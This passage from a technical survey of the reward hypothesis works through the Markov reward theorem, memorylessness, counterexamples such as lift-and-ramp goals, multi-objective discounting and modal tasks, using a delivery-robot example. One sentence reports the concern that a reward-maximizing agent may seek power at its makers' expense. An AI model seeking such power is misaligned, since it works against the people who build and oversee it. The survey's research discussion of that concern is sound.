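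The two designers differ in how they judge finished histories. The additive designer values two completed deliveries at 16, so she is indifferent between one delivery for certain and an even chance of two deliveries or none. The original designer values two deliveries at 12 even when both parcels have certainly arrived, so she prefers the one sure delivery. Their choices among plans for the fragile robot would not reveal this difference. Pitis's multipliers above 1 cannot be read as probabilities in this way, since no probability is greater than 1.

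### Is memorylessness a demand of reason?

Shakerinava and colleagues describe memorylessness as simple and reasonable, and note that it lets the agent forget past events and focus on future ones. The best argument that rationality requires it is that nobody can change the past. A designer who keeps a robot on a failing route because it has already spent an hour there commits the sunk cost fallacy. Memorylessness rules this out when the robot's current state does not depend on that hour.

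But the past can also affect which future is worth having. The designer who values dc at 9 wants a charge after a delivery, and this is not a sunk-cost error. Nor does it lead her to abandon her own plans, because she wants a charge to follow the delivery before it happens and still wants one afterwards. As with stationarity, rationality plausibly requires only consistency over time, and her preferences are consistent in that way.

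Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, shows this in a general setting. He considers a person who chooses how much to consume over a finite number of periods and whose attitudes to time and risk may depend on the whole history, for example through wealth or habit. His axioms include dynamic consistency but not memorylessness or expected utility. He still obtains a recursive formula, in which the value of a plan depends on the history, current consumption and the values of the possible continuations.

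Haskell then works out how much of the history the person needs to remember. He merges two histories if they end in the same physical state, are equally good whenever the same plan follows both, and remain equivalent after any shared next step. The distinctions that remain are the smallest addition to the physical state that supports the recursive formula. If the constraints on consumption also depend only on this enlarged state, and some technical conditions hold, the person can choose optimally without remembering anything else. The designer who values dc at 9 might need to add only one yes-or-no entry, recording whether the last step was a delivery.

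A designer whose preferences violate memorylessness can usually restore it by enlarging the state, as with Pitis's internal states, and rationality does not determine which definition of the state she should start from. In the extreme case, where the state is the whole history, even path-obliviousness excludes nothing, because two histories with the same start and the same end are the same history. Every utility is then a potential. Memorylessness is therefore a condition imposed for convenience, and how much the designer must add to the state to restore it depends on the goal. Some goals need only one extra entry, but if she wants the robot never to repeat a sequence of corridors, she needs a record that grows with every trip.

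## The Markov reward theorem (2023)

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh proved their theorems for an agent in a controlled Markov process, where the current state and action determine the chances of the next state. A year later, Bowling and colleagues dropped that restriction and proved a theorem that covers any environment with finitely many observations and actions. They also connected the theorem to Sutton's sentence by stating how they interpreted each phrase.

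### Four assumptions

An environment, in their sense, is a rule that gives the chance of each next observation from everything that has happened so far. The delivery robot's building could have a lift that fails on every hundredth trip, even though the robot never sees a trip counter. The assumptions are these:

- *Goals and purposes*: a goal is a ranking of lotteries over finite histories.
- *Preferences between policies*: let Dₙ(π) be the lottery over histories of length n that policy π produces in the given environment. Policy π is at least as good as policy σ if there is a length N such that Dₙ(π) ≽ Dₙ(σ) for every n from N on.
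- *The cumulative sum*: each transition has a reward r(t) and a discount γ(t) from 0 to 1. Let Vₙ(π) be the expected value of the sum in White's formula up to the n-th reward. Policy π earns at least as much as σ if there is a length N such that Vₙ(π) ≥ Vₙ(σ) for every n from N on.
- *Well thought of*: for any goal, some r and γ rank all policies exactly as the goal does.

The last assumption is the strict reading of "well thought of", which requires a reward to get every comparison right, not just the best policy. The second assumption is needed because the goal ranks only finite histories, but an agent may run forever. Bowling and colleagues describe this assumption as one simple way to handle endless sequences, and mention the conditions of Sobel and Pitis as alternatives.

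An agent with a Markov reward may still need memory to act well. In the building with the unreliable lift, the reward for a delivery depends only on the delivery, but the robot has to count its trips to know when to take the ramp. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh could guarantee memoryless optimal policies only because their agent sees the state.

### An axiom with the discount inside it

The fifth axiom comes from a way of comparing differences in utility through choices alone. Suppose that putting t in front of two lotteries A and B shrinks the advantage of A over B to γ(t) times its size:

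u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)(u(A) − u(B)).

Moving the negative terms to the other side gives

u(t·A) + γ(t)u(B) = u(t·B) + γ(t)u(A).

Now divide by 1 + γ(t). The coefficients become 1/(1 + γ(t)) and γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)), which add up to 1, so each side is the expected utility of a lottery. With p = 1/(1 + γ(t)), the condition no longer needs any utilities:

p(t·A) + (1−p)B ~ p(t·B) + (1−p)A.

This condition, called *temporal γ-indifference*, must hold for all lotteries A and B and every transition t. Von Neumann and Morgenstern used the same device, with even chances, in their example of tea, coffee and milk.

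For the robot, let t be a delivery with γ(d) = ½, so that p = ⅔. Both lotteries give a ⅔ chance of a delivery. In the left one, A follows the delivery, so its chance of ⅔ is halved to give a weight of ⅓. B comes without a delivery and has a chance of ⅓, which is also its weight. Since the two futures have equal weights, swapping them changes nothing.

If γ(t) = 1, the two outcomes of each lottery are equally likely, and the axiom makes the agent indifferent to which of two histories the transition delays, as an additive agent is. If γ(t) = 0, the lotteries reduce to t·A and t·B, so nothing after t matters.

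A single pair of futures is enough to fix γ(t). With A = d and B = ε, the designer's indifference between d for certain and a two-thirds chance of dd, with ε otherwise, gives γ(d) = ½. The axiom is strong because the same odds must then work for every other pair. If she valued dc at 7.5 instead of 7, adding a delivery would shrink the gap between ε and c from 2 to 0.5, a factor of ¼, so no single γ(d) would fit both pairs.

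### The theorem and its proof

The Markov reward theorem says that a ranking of lotteries satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and temporal γ-indifference if and only if it has an expected utility u with u(ε) = 0 and

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h), with γ(t) from 0 to 1.

To derive the formula from the axioms, take the utility that the four axioms supply and shift it so that u(ε) = 0. Put A = h and B = ε in the fifth axiom and multiply by 1 + γ(t). Since t·ε is just t, this gives

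u(t·h) + γ(t)u(ε) = u(t) + γ(t)u(h).

The second term is 0, and defining r(t) as u(t) gives the formula.

For the other direction, suppose that the formula holds. Any ranking by expected utility satisfies the first four axioms. Averaging the formula over the histories in a lottery A gives u(t·A) − γ(t)u(A) = r(t). The right-hand side doesn't depend on A, so any other lottery B gives the same value:

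u(t·A) − γ(t)u(A) = u(t·B) − γ(t)u(B).

Adding γ(t)u(A) + γ(t)u(B) to both sides and dividing by 1 + γ(t) leads back to the fifth axiom.

The proof is shorter than those of Epstein, Pitis, and Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh because it doesn't have to show that two utilities for one ranking differ only by a shift and a scale. But the temporal γ-indifference axiom nearly restates the conclusion as an indifference between lotteries, with the discount already in it. Someone who doubts that a discounted sum can express her goal has little reason to accept it, though she might find memorylessness plausible on its own. The axiom is more useful as a test, because it turns the formula into questions about gambles that a designer can answer.

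The proof does not use the upper limit on γ(t). It requires γ(t) ≥ 0 so that the weights are probabilities, and it also holds for γ(t) = 1.2. Epstein derived his limit from bounded utility, and Pitis argued against having one. In this theorem, the limit is part of the assumption about what a cumulative sum is.

Applying the formula repeatedly shows that the utility of a history t₁t₂…tₙ is its discounted sum of rewards. The expected utility of Dₙ(π) is therefore Vₙ(π) for every n, so the goal and the reward give the same ranking of policies, as the fourth assumption requires.

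Bowling and colleagues conclude that, under their four assumptions, the hypothesis holds for Markov rewards if and only if the five axioms do. The "only if" is too strong for policies, because comparisons between policies use only long histories of equal length. Suppose the designer keeps her original utilities, except that she values a lone charge at 8 and a lone delivery at −2. With cc still worth −4, the formula requires −4 = 8 + 8γ(c), so γ(c) would have to be −1.5, and the fifth axiom fails. But the change affects only histories of length one, so in every environment she still ranks policies as before, and the original rewards and discounts still reproduce that ranking. The theorem itself concerns her whole ranking of lotteries, and the axioms are necessary for a reward to reproduce that ranking.

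### The robot's rewards and their zero

The formula makes it easy to read rewards off a table of utilities. The single steps give r(c) = −2 and r(d) = 8. For any history h whose utility is not 0, the discount is

γ(t) = (u(t·h) − u(t)) / u(h).

With h = d, this gives γ(c) = (6 + 2)/8 = 1 and γ(d) = (12 − 8)/8 = ½, the same multipliers that reproduced her values for dc and cc. By the same formula, the longer history ddc is worth 8 + ½ × 7 = 11.5 and dcd is worth 8 + ½ × 6 = 11. She should therefore prefer ddc, which has the charge at the end, and if she doesn't, no Markov reward fits her goal.

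The preferences determine γ completely, unless the designer finds all lotteries equally good. They determine r only up to a choice of unit. One might expect r to have a free zero as well, since a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility does. If we add a constant k to every utility, the new utility v = u + k satisfies

v(t·h) = r(t) + k(1 − γ(t)) + γ(t)v(h).

The rewards r(t) + k(1 − γ(t)) represent the same ranking as r(t) only if the agent also receives a final reward of k, suitably discounted, when the history stops. A plain sum of rewards has no such final reward and gives the empty history a value of 0, so k must be 0.

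Adding the same number to every reward alters the ranking. If every reward goes up by 3, a charge earns 1 instead of −2, so a single charge becomes better than doing nothing, although the designer thinks it is worse. Comparisons between histories of different lengths therefore fix the zero of the reward. With a constant discount, comparisons between histories of equal length would stay the same, because the increase would add the same amount to each. The robot's discounts vary, so even these comparisons can change. Originally dc beats cd by 7 to 6, but after the increase it loses by 11.5 to 12.

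### Asking the designer

The paper's appendix gives an algorithm that finds r and γ by asking about preferences. It has four steps:

1. List the empty history, every single transition t and every doubled transition t·t. For the robot, these are ε, c, d, cc and dd.
2. Sort them from worst to best.
3. For each history, search for the gamble between the best and the worst that is equally good, until successive guesses differ by less than a chosen tolerance.
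4. Subtract the break-even chance of ε from each of the others to get utilities with u(ε) = 0. Then r(t) = u(t) and γ(t) = u(t·t)/u(t) − 1.

The last expression follows from u(t·t) = u(t) + γ(t)u(t). The robot's break-even chances of dd are 1 for dd, 0.75 for d, 0.25 for ε, 0.125 for c and 0 for cc. Subtracting 0.25 from each gives utilities of 0.75, 0.5, 0, −0.125 and −0.25, in the same order. So r(d) = 0.5 and r(c) = −0.125, which are the earlier rewards divided by 16. The discounts are 0.75/0.5 − 1 = ½ for d and 0.25/0.125 − 1 = 1 for c, as before.

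The number of questions the designer must answer depends on the number of transitions, not on how long the histories can be. For m transitions, the questions needed for sorting grow in proportion to m log m, and those needed for the searches in proportion to m. Bowling and colleagues call the algorithm efficient, which it is compared with asking for the utility of every history, but it is impractical for a human designer. A robot with 50 possible observations and 4 actions has 200 transitions, which gives a list of 401 histories. Sorting them takes about 3,000 comparisons, and finding the break-even points to within one part in a thousand takes about 4,000 more. A robot with a camera has far more than 50 observations. The algorithm is better understood as a proof that the reward can be constructed from finitely many answers.

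The printed search routine also needs repair. It starts the probability of the worst history at 1 and multiplies it by 3/2 whenever the history being tested is better than the gamble. The probability should decrease in that case, and an increase from 1 gives 1.5, which is not a valid probability. Repeatedly halving the interval that contains the correct probability works.

A more serious problem is the division by u(t), which fails for any transition that is as good as doing nothing. Such transitions are common. In the maze with a reward of 1 at the exit, every step that doesn't reach the exit earns 0. If waiting (w) earns 0, then ww is worth 0 whatever γ(w) is, so the utility of ww can't be used to find γ(w). The designer can instead put every transition t in front of one fixed transition b whose utility is not 0, and calculate the discount as (u(t·b) − u(t))/u(b). This takes about the same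 number of questions, and small errors matter less. If every measured utility may be wrong by 0.005, the paper's method can give a discount as high as 1.125 for a charge, whereas using d as the fixed transition gives at most 1.03.

The algorithm also assumes that the axioms hold. It never queries the designer about dc, so it would return the same rewards and discounts whether she values dc at 7 or 14, with no sign that they misrepresent her goal if the value is 14. She needs to check at least some mixed histories before relying on the result.

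### One rule for three kinds of task

White's formula covers both discounted and episodic tasks. The designer does not have to choose between them in advance, because her preferences among gambles determine γ.

To bring in average reward, Bowling and colleagues prove that if γ is 1 everywhere and one policy has a higher long-run average reward than another, its running total is eventually higher too. This holds because, after enough steps, the better policy's average reward so far stays above the midpoint between the two long-run averages, and the worse policy's stays below it. For example, suppose one policy earns 1 at every step, and another earns 100 at the first step and 0.9 at every later one. The first policy's total is lower through step 990, equal at step 991 and higher from step 992 on.

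Policies with equal averages can still have different running totals. A policy with rewards 5, 1, 1, 1, … always has 4 more than one that earns 1 at every step. Bowling and colleagues show that the rule breaks such ties in favour of the policy with the larger *bias value*, which is the limit, as n grows, of the total reward over n steps minus n times the average. A designer who cares only about the average would call these two policies equally good, so the rule doesn't represent her preferences exactly.

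The rule adds a similar tie-breaker to discounted reward. Let γ = ½, and compare a policy that earns 1 on the first step and nothing afterward with one that earns nothing on the first step and 1 on every later step. Both have an infinite-horizon discounted return of 1, so most textbooks would call them equally good. But after n steps the second policy's return is only 1 − (½)ⁿ⁻¹, so the rule ranks the first policy higher.

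### Policies that the rule cannot rank

When γ is 1 everywhere, comparing running totals in this way is the overtaking criterion applied to expected rewards, and it likewise leaves some pairs of policies unranked. For example, if one policy earns 1, −2, 2, −2, 2, … and another earns 0 at every step, the first policy's running total alternates between 1 and −1, so it is ahead at odd lengths and behind at even ones. At each length the designer prefers one of the two lotteries, but the preference reverses at every step, so neither policy is at least as good as the other from any point on.

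Completeness for lotteries over finite histories therefore doesn't imply completeness for policies. If these are the only two policies available, neither is at least as good as the other, so there is no maximum. The theorem still holds, because the pair is unranked under both the goal and the reward.

This can happen with discounting too. With γ = ½ and rewards of 1, −3, 3, −3, 3, …, the running totals are 1, −½, ¼, −⅛, …, which also keep crossing 0. Here the gap is harmless because it can arise only when the two discounted returns are exactly equal, so the designer can treat them as a tie. Without discounting, the swings need not shrink. Multiplying the rewards in the first example by a thousand gives totals that alternate between 1,000 and −1,000. Jonsson and Voorneveld's limit rule ranks that pair as a tie because the discounted sum of the differences approaches 0 as the discount approaches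 1. That ranking is reasonable if nobody knows when the robot will stop, but a designer who plans to switch it off after an even number of steps should avoid the alternating policy.

### When the designer sends the reward

So far the agent could compute the reward from its own transitions. For objective goals, Bowling and colleagues instead rank histories of the designer's observations. These may include the robot's actions and things its camera doesn't show, such as whose desk a parcel is on. The theorem still holds, because its proof doesn't depend on what a transition contains. For example, if the designer sees the full state of the world and the robot's actions, the theorem gives a reward and a discount for each state-action pair, even if the robot sees only part of the state.

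However, the discount now depends on things that only the designer observes. She could send the robot two numbers at each step, r and γ. Bowling and colleagues instead have her send only the discounted reward, so the robot still receives a single reward at each step, as is usual. For the history ddc, she sends 8, then ½ × 8 = 4, then ¼ × (−2) = −½. These add up to 11.5, the utility of ddc.

If the robot receives only the discounted reward, its first delivery earns 8, its second 4 and its third 2, even if its observations are the same each time. The designer's r depends only on the latest step, but the signal the robot receives also depends on how many deliveries came before. If shutting down for the night has γ = 0, every later reward is 0, so the robot has nothing to learn from the next day unless the designer restarts the discounting each morning. Sending r and γ separately avoids these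 problems, but then the signal is no longer the single number in Sutton's statement of the hypothesis. The theorem fits that statement only if the robot already knows the discounts, as it does when γ is constant, or if γ is always 1.

### Where memorylessness and temporal indifference part

Bowling and colleagues state that, given the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, their fifth axiom is equivalent to memorylessness when γ(t) can be any non-negative number. This is correct for γ(t) above 0. The fifth axiom then implies memorylessness because putting t in front multiplies differences in utility by a positive number, which preserves their order. The theorem of Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh shows that memorylessness implies the fifth axiom.

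The claim fails at γ(t) = 0. Let s be the robot's shutdown, with γ(s) = 0. Then s·c and s·d are equally good, since nothing after the shutdown matters. Memorylessness requires that s·c ≽ s·d if and only if c ≽ d. The left side is true, but the right side is false because the designer prefers a delivery to a charge. Memorylessness therefore fails even though temporal γ-indifference holds. The paper's proof does not cover this case because it assumes γ(t) > 0.

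The case matters because a discount of 0 is how White's formula ends an episode. In 2025, Shakerinava and colleagues restated memorylessness to allow it, though they did not present the change as a correction. In their version, each event either preserves the ranking of everything that can follow it or makes all continuations equally good. They call events of the latter kind terminal, and their proof shows that an event is terminal exactly when its multiplier is 0. The new version is equivalent to temporal γ-indifference for every γ(t) of 0 or more. The conditions then differ only in which multipliers they allow:

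| Multiplier of t | Memorylessness (2022) | Memorylessness with terminal events (2025) | Temporal γ-indifference (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | yes | yes |
| Above 0 and up to 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Above 1 | yes | yes | no |

Shakerinava and colleagues also use a stricter form of temporal γ-indifference, with one γ for all events, to derive the ordinary constant discount. Even a standard episodic task violates this stricter form if its discount is 0.9 during the episode and 0 at the end.

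### What "settling" means

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* lists the conditions a goal must satisfy for the hypothesis to be true, and Bowling and colleagues warn that this result is not "a simple affirmation or refutation". The hypothesis is false if every ranking of lotteries counts as a goal, since the designer who values dc at 9 has an intelligible goal that no Markov reward expresses. It becomes true if only rankings that satisfy the five axioms count, but the theorem does not establish whether goals should be restricted in this way.

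Abel and colleagues point out in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that any goal expressed as a Markov reward must satisfy all five axioms, so designers should ask whether the axioms are appropriate for their goal. An engineer who gives each delivery a reward of 8 and uses a discount of ½ has decided that one sure delivery is as good as a two-thirds chance of two. She may never have considered that gamble, and might disagree if she did.

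Psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky have shown that people's choices often violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that the goals a person expresses are distinct from how she behaves in pursuing them. That is a good answer when someone knows what she wants but makes mistakes pursuing it, and a weaker one when her choices are the only evidence of her goal. Their own algorithm is an example of the second case, because it learns a reward entirely from a designer's answers about gambles. If her answers are inconsistent, there may be no underlying ranking for the reward to represent.

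David Abel, one of the paper's four authors, returned to the assumptions with the psychologist Mark Ho in *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026). They compare rewards to expressions in a language and preferences to what the expressions mean. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two reward functions mean the same thing if they express the same preferences. Given the same discounts, the robot's rewards of 8 and −2 therefore mean the same thing as the algorithm's 0.5 and −0.125.

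On this view, the theorem's first two assumptions specify what rewards are about: rankings of finite histories, and policies that are eventually better. Abel and Ho consider the rule for policies natural but "just one choice", and expect that many others remain to be explored. They cite a different approach by Ávila Pires and colleagues (2025), in which an agent tracks a running stock so that it can pursue goals such as keeping a total within a given range. Changing the rule for policies can also change which goals can be expressed. Pitis's horizon continuity excludes the goal of maximizing the long-run average, while under the eventual rule a plain sum of rewards ranks policies correctly for that goal whenever their averages differ.

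## Goals that depend on the past or on what might have happened (2021–2026)

The Markov reward theorem leaves out any designer whose ranking of what comes next depends on what has already happened. Many ordinary instructions are like this. Suppose that the delivery robot carries a parcel upstairs and comes back down, and that it can take the lift or the ramp each way. To spread the wear, the designer wants it to use each of them once:

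| | Down by lift | Down by ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Up by lift | bad | good |
| Up by ramp | good | bad |

If a traveler assigns utility 1 to good trips and 0 to bad trips, her ranking of lotteries over trips satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, but no Markov reward expresses it.

### One way up, the other way down

Abel and colleagues built a counterexample with this structure in 2021. It has two states with the same two actions in each, and either action takes the agent from the first state to the second. The acceptable policies are the two that choose a different action in each state.

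Suppose the discount γ is constant. Let w and x be the rewards for going up by lift and by ramp, and y and z the rewards for coming down by lift and by ramp. The good trips are worth w + γz and x + γy, and the bad ones w + γy and x + γz. Each pair adds up to w + x + γ(y + z), so no reward can make both good trips better than both bad ones.

A variable discount does not help. Under White's formula, putting a transition in front of two options never reverses their order. The designer prefers the ramp down after going up by lift, so she would have to prefer the ramp down in general. But after going up by ramp she prefers the lift down, so she would also have to prefer the lift down in general. Bowling and colleagues call this the entailment type of counterexample and trace it to a violation of temporal γ-indifference. Their argument uses only one of the two ways up, but the contradiction needs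 both, because a designer who wants the ramp down after going up by lift may simply like the ramp.

The result also holds if the robot goes up and down forever. In any MDP, one can make a suboptimal policy optimal by changing its action in one state at a time, with no change lowering its value. The two acceptable policies differ in both states. If one were worse than the other, the first change on its way to the optimum would produce an unacceptable policy that is at least as good. If both were optimal, either action would be optimal in either state, so the unacceptable policies would be optimal too.

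A set of acceptable policies can therefore have a reward only if such single changes can lead from any member to any other without leaving the set. The goal "use the lift at least once" passes this test. A reward of 1 per lift ride, without discounting, gives the four trips returns of 2, 1, 1 and 0, so every acceptable trip scores higher than the unacceptable one. But no reward can give the three acceptable trips equal returns without giving the fourth the same return.

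Abel and colleagues also show how to test whether a given goal has a reward. The value of a policy is the sum of the rewards, each multiplied by the expected discounted number of times the policy collects it, so requiring one policy to beat another gives a linear inequality in the rewards. A linear program can then find rewards that satisfy all the inequalities or show that none exist. For a set of acceptable policies, the only comparisons needed are with policies that differ from one of them in a single state. The researchers ran this test on random sets of policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, drawing 200 sets for each setting. In nearly every setting, some sets had no reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike, as the argument about single changes suggests.

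One solution is to use several rewards at once. In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, Miura (2023) proves that every non-degenerate set of deterministic policies has a multidimensional Markov reward that characterizes it. For the lift and the ramp, one reward could count lift rides and another ramp rides, and each total would have to reach 1. The restriction to deterministic policies matters here because a robot that tosses a coin for each leg averages one lift ride and one ramp ride, which meets both requirements, but goes up and down the same way half the time.

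### Instructions for places the agent never visits

The other counterexample in Abel and colleagues is the goal that Pitis's axiom on unrealizable actions excludes. The environment has two states, and one action in the first state keeps the agent there. The only acceptable policy takes that action and also chooses a particular action in the second state, which the agent never reaches. Bowling and colleagues call this the steady-state type. The goal satisfies all five axioms but breaks their rule of comparing policies by the histories they produce.

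The two types respond differently to a change in the environment. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that somebody carries a robot from the ground floor to the first floor, its instructions for the first floor affect its histories. A reward of 1 for following the instructions on either floor then makes the acceptable policy the only optimal one. No such change makes a reward possible for the lift and the ramp. Abel and colleagues note that no reward works for their entailment example, whatever the transition probabilities or discount.

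Another of their examples can be of either type. A robot on a grid must always move in the same direction, whichever it chooses, and its state is only its position. If it can start in any cell, all four acceptable policies would have to be optimal from every cell, which would make every direction optimal everywhere. If it always starts in the same cell, a designer can get the right behaviour by giving a reward of 1 for any first move and for each move that continues outwards along the four straight lines from that cell. The reward still can't express the requirement that the robot's policy also be uniform in cells it never enters, but few designers would care about that.

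### Two objectives with different patience

A goal can also depend on the past when each of its parts has a perfectly good Markov reward. In the 2023 paper, Pitis considers an agent that chooses each day between work and play. Play earns 0.5 with a discount of 0.5, since its pleasure is mostly immediate. Work earns 0.3 with a discount of 0.9. The agent values a plan by adding up the two discounted sums:

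| Plan | Play | Work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play for ever | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Work for ever | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

Playing once and then working is better than working forever (a total of 3.20 against 3.00). Adding a day of play before both reverses the order (3.18 against 3.20). This reversal violates memorylessness, so no Markov reward can represent these preferences, even with a discount that depends on the transition. The preferences still satisfy the four classical axioms because the total is an ordinary utility.

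The reversal happens because the relative weight of the two objectives changes over time. Each day multiplies the weight of work by 0.9 and the weight of play by 0.5, so the weight of work relative to play grows by a factor of 1.8 a day, or about 19-fold after five days. Seen from the first day, play is worth more than work on that day (0.5 against 0.3) but less on the second (0.25 against 0.27).

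An agent that forgets this and returns to the original weights each morning plays that day and plans to work from the next. It therefore plays forever, which is the worst plan in the table. In Halevy's terms, its preferences are time invariant but not stationary, so they cannot be time consistent.

Pitis proves that the problem is general. He assumes that each objective and the combined ranking satisfy the four axioms and dynamic consistency, and that the combined ranking is indifferent between two prospects whenever every objective is. John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that, under the four axioms and this last condition, the combined utility is a weighted sum of the individual ones, plus a constant. Now compare two policies for tomorrow onwards, and let D₁ and D₂ be the differences they make to work and play. With weights w₁ and w₂, the difference seen from today is

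w₁ × 0.9 × D₁ + w₂ × 0.5 × D₂.

If the combined ranking had a Markov reward with its own discount γ, the difference would also have to be

γ(w₁D₁ + w₂D₂).

Suppose one policy plays tomorrow with probability ½, another plays the day after for certain, and both work the rest of the time. They are worth the same under the play objective, so D₂ = 0, but they lose different amounts of work, and the two expressions agree only if γ = 0.9. If the first probability is raised to 0.9, the policies tie on work but differ on play, so γ must be 0.5. To avoid this contradiction, all objectives with nonzero weight must have the same discount.

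His remedy is to let the weights depend on the history. After each step, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount and divides it by the overall discount. It has to store only one extra number per objective, not its full history. If the overall discount is 0.9, the weight of work stays at 1 and the weight of play is multiplied by 0.5/0.9 each day. Playing then earns 0.5 on the first day, 0.28 on the second and 0.15 on the third, while working always earns 0.3, so the agent plays once and then works, as planned. The theorem does not determine the overall discount. An overall discount of 1, with both weights shrinking, gives the same choices, and Pitis leaves open which one is right.

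The remedy makes the agent consistent, but the agent must then follow its first-day preferences on every later day, which is troubling when the objectives belong to different people. For example, a household robot might serve Alice, who discounts at 0.9 per day, and Bob, who discounts at 0.5. After five days, the weight of Bob's wishes relative to Alice's has fallen to about a nineteenth of its initial value, and it keeps shrinking, although Bob is as impatient on the sixth day as he was on the first.

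Pitis therefore proposes a compromise called historical discounting, in which the agent mixes the inherited weights with fresh ones at every step. In his example, a person's taste for daily play gives way over ten steps to a taste for playing once every ten. With no weight on the past, the agent plays for five steps before settling into the new pattern, which is worth 2.635 by the standards of the first day. With 95 per cent of the weight on the past, it plays once, works for 23 steps and then settles into the new pattern, for a value of 3.163. A fully consistent agent achieves 3.200 but never plays again. Giving up about one per cent of the first planner's value to let later preferences count seems worthwhile, though it allows a small amount of the inconsistency that the axioms were meant to exclude.

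### Keeping an option open

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study instructions such as "you should always be *able* to return to the start state", which an agent can obey without ever going back. They call such tasks modal, after the philosophical term for what is possible or necessary. A modal reward depends on the state, the action and all of the environment's transition probabilities. In one of their examples, the agent gets 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for entering any state from which it cannot return.

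Suppose a robot can deliver a parcel through a fire door, which is worth 1, or by a detour, which is worth 0.5. In one building the door opens from both sides. In another it locks behind the robot, and the designer subtracts 1 for the lost way back. She prefers the door in the first building (1 against 0.5) and the detour in the second (0.5 against 0). But "through the door, then deliver" is the same history in both buildings, so a ranking of histories must order it and the detour the same way in both. Her goal is therefore not a ranking of histories. It conflicts with the first assumption of Bowling and colleagues, which defines a goal without reference to the environment, so the problem arises before their axioms are considered.

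In a single known building, the designer can avoid the difficulty by attaching the penalty to the door. Skalse and Abate prove that for any modal reward and any one environment, some ordinary Markov reward ranks the policies in the same way. They add that no ordinary reward does so in every environment unless the modal reward is "vacuous". They define a vacuous reward as one that an ordinary reward can match in every environment, so this second claim is true by definition, and examples like the fire door are needed to show that non-vacuous modal rewards matter. Abel and colleagues had proved something similar for sets of acceptable policies, which may have a reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

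Skalse and Abate think a separate reward for each environment is not good enough. The designer would have to list every state from which the robot can get back, which requires already having a model of the building. The point of reinforcement learning, however, is to pursue a goal in surroundings that nobody has described in advance.

The designer may want the robot to keep a way back only because she may need to recall it. If she recalls it one time in ten, a penalty of 10 for failing to come when called is equal in expectation to the modal penalty of 1, and it depends only on what happens. This captures what she ultimately cares about, and I suspect it covers many modal instructions, but it relies on the probabilities being accurate. Skalse and Abate point out that a simulator may understate risks. If a simulated robot slips at the top of the stairs once in a million times and the real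 one slips once in a hundred, a robot trained on expected penalties will walk too close to the edge, while one instructed to avoid any place from which it could fall will stay away. The modal instruction doesn't protect against this if the simulator leaves out the possibility of slipping altogether.

### Putting the memory into the state

The usual way to handle goals that depend on the past is to enlarge the state. In the lift and ramp example, one extra entry recording how the robot got upstairs is enough, because a reward of 1 for coming down the other way then expresses the goal exactly. Bowling and colleagues report that a simple procedure for constructing states, published in 2022 by a group that included several of them, resolves the entailment counterexample. The weights in the work-and-play example enlarge the state in the same way.

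Memory does not help with the fire door, because the robot's past is the same in both buildings. Adding an entry for "can still get back" would restore a Markov reward, but someone who knows the building has to fill it in. The designer could settle for a substitute that depends on the past, such as a penalty for passing through any door that the robot has not yet seen open from the far side. That works in every building, but it causes needless detours where the door is harmless.

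Reward machines are a systematic way to add memory. A reward machine has a fixed number of internal states, changes state when certain events occur, and gives rewards that depend on its current state. A machine for the stairs needs one internal state for each way up. Abel and Ho list reward machines and temporal logic, a formal language for conditions such as "always" and "eventually", among the ways of stating goals that express more than Markov rewards. The extra entries can greatly increase the number of states. A robot that must clean each of 20 rooms exactly once has to record which rooms it has cleaned, which multiplies the number of states by 2²⁰, or about a million.

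Adding memory to rewards is not enough to express some goals. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that temporal logic and long-run average rewards can produce a ranking of policies that neither Markov rewards nor reward machines can. For example, suppose a robot enters the server room with probability p at each step, and the designer ranks policies by the probability that it never enters. Over an endless run, this probability is 1 if p = 0 and 0 for every positive p. A discounted sum of rewards changes continuously with p, even with a reward machine's memory. If it gives every positive p the same value, it must give p = 0 that value too, so it cannot rank the policy that never enters above the rest.

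The rule for policies in the Markov reward theorem treats this case differently. With a reward of −1 for entering and a discount of 0 afterwards, a robot with p = 0.01 scores higher than one with p = 0.02 at every finite length, although both will eventually enter. Most designers would want that distinction, so the inexpressible goal arguably describes what they want less well than this reward does.

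Enlarging the state until it includes the whole history makes the reward hypothesis trivial. Some theorists start with the whole history as the state and drop the reward. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, maximizes expected discounted reward while weighing a very large class of possible environments that need not be Markov. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, replace its discounted sum with any continuous utility function of the history and prove that an optimal policy still exists. They do this partly because an agent that maximizes a reward signal may seek power at its makers' expense, whatever rewards they choose.

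They remark that results on the reward hypothesis typically rest on Markov assumptions that their setting lacks. This is true of Pitis and of Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, but the theorem of Bowling and colleagues allows non-Markov environments and applies the Markov restriction only to the reward. The more important difference is that a whole history never recurs, so in practice a Markov reward gives an agent in their setting little help with learning and is mainly a compact way to write down the goal.

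## Risk, constraints and fairness against the independence axiom (1953–2026)

Enlarging the state can help a designer whose ranking violates memorylessness, because her ranking of whole histories may still satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. It does not help if her ranking violates independence, because every ranking by expected return satisfies that axiom, even when the reward depends on the whole past. Some common attitudes to risk, limits on averages and ideas of fairness conflict with independence.

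### Allais's tickets

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known objection to independence. In a common version of his example, a person draws one of 100 tickets and chooses between options that pay these prizes, in millions of dollars:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 5 | 0 |

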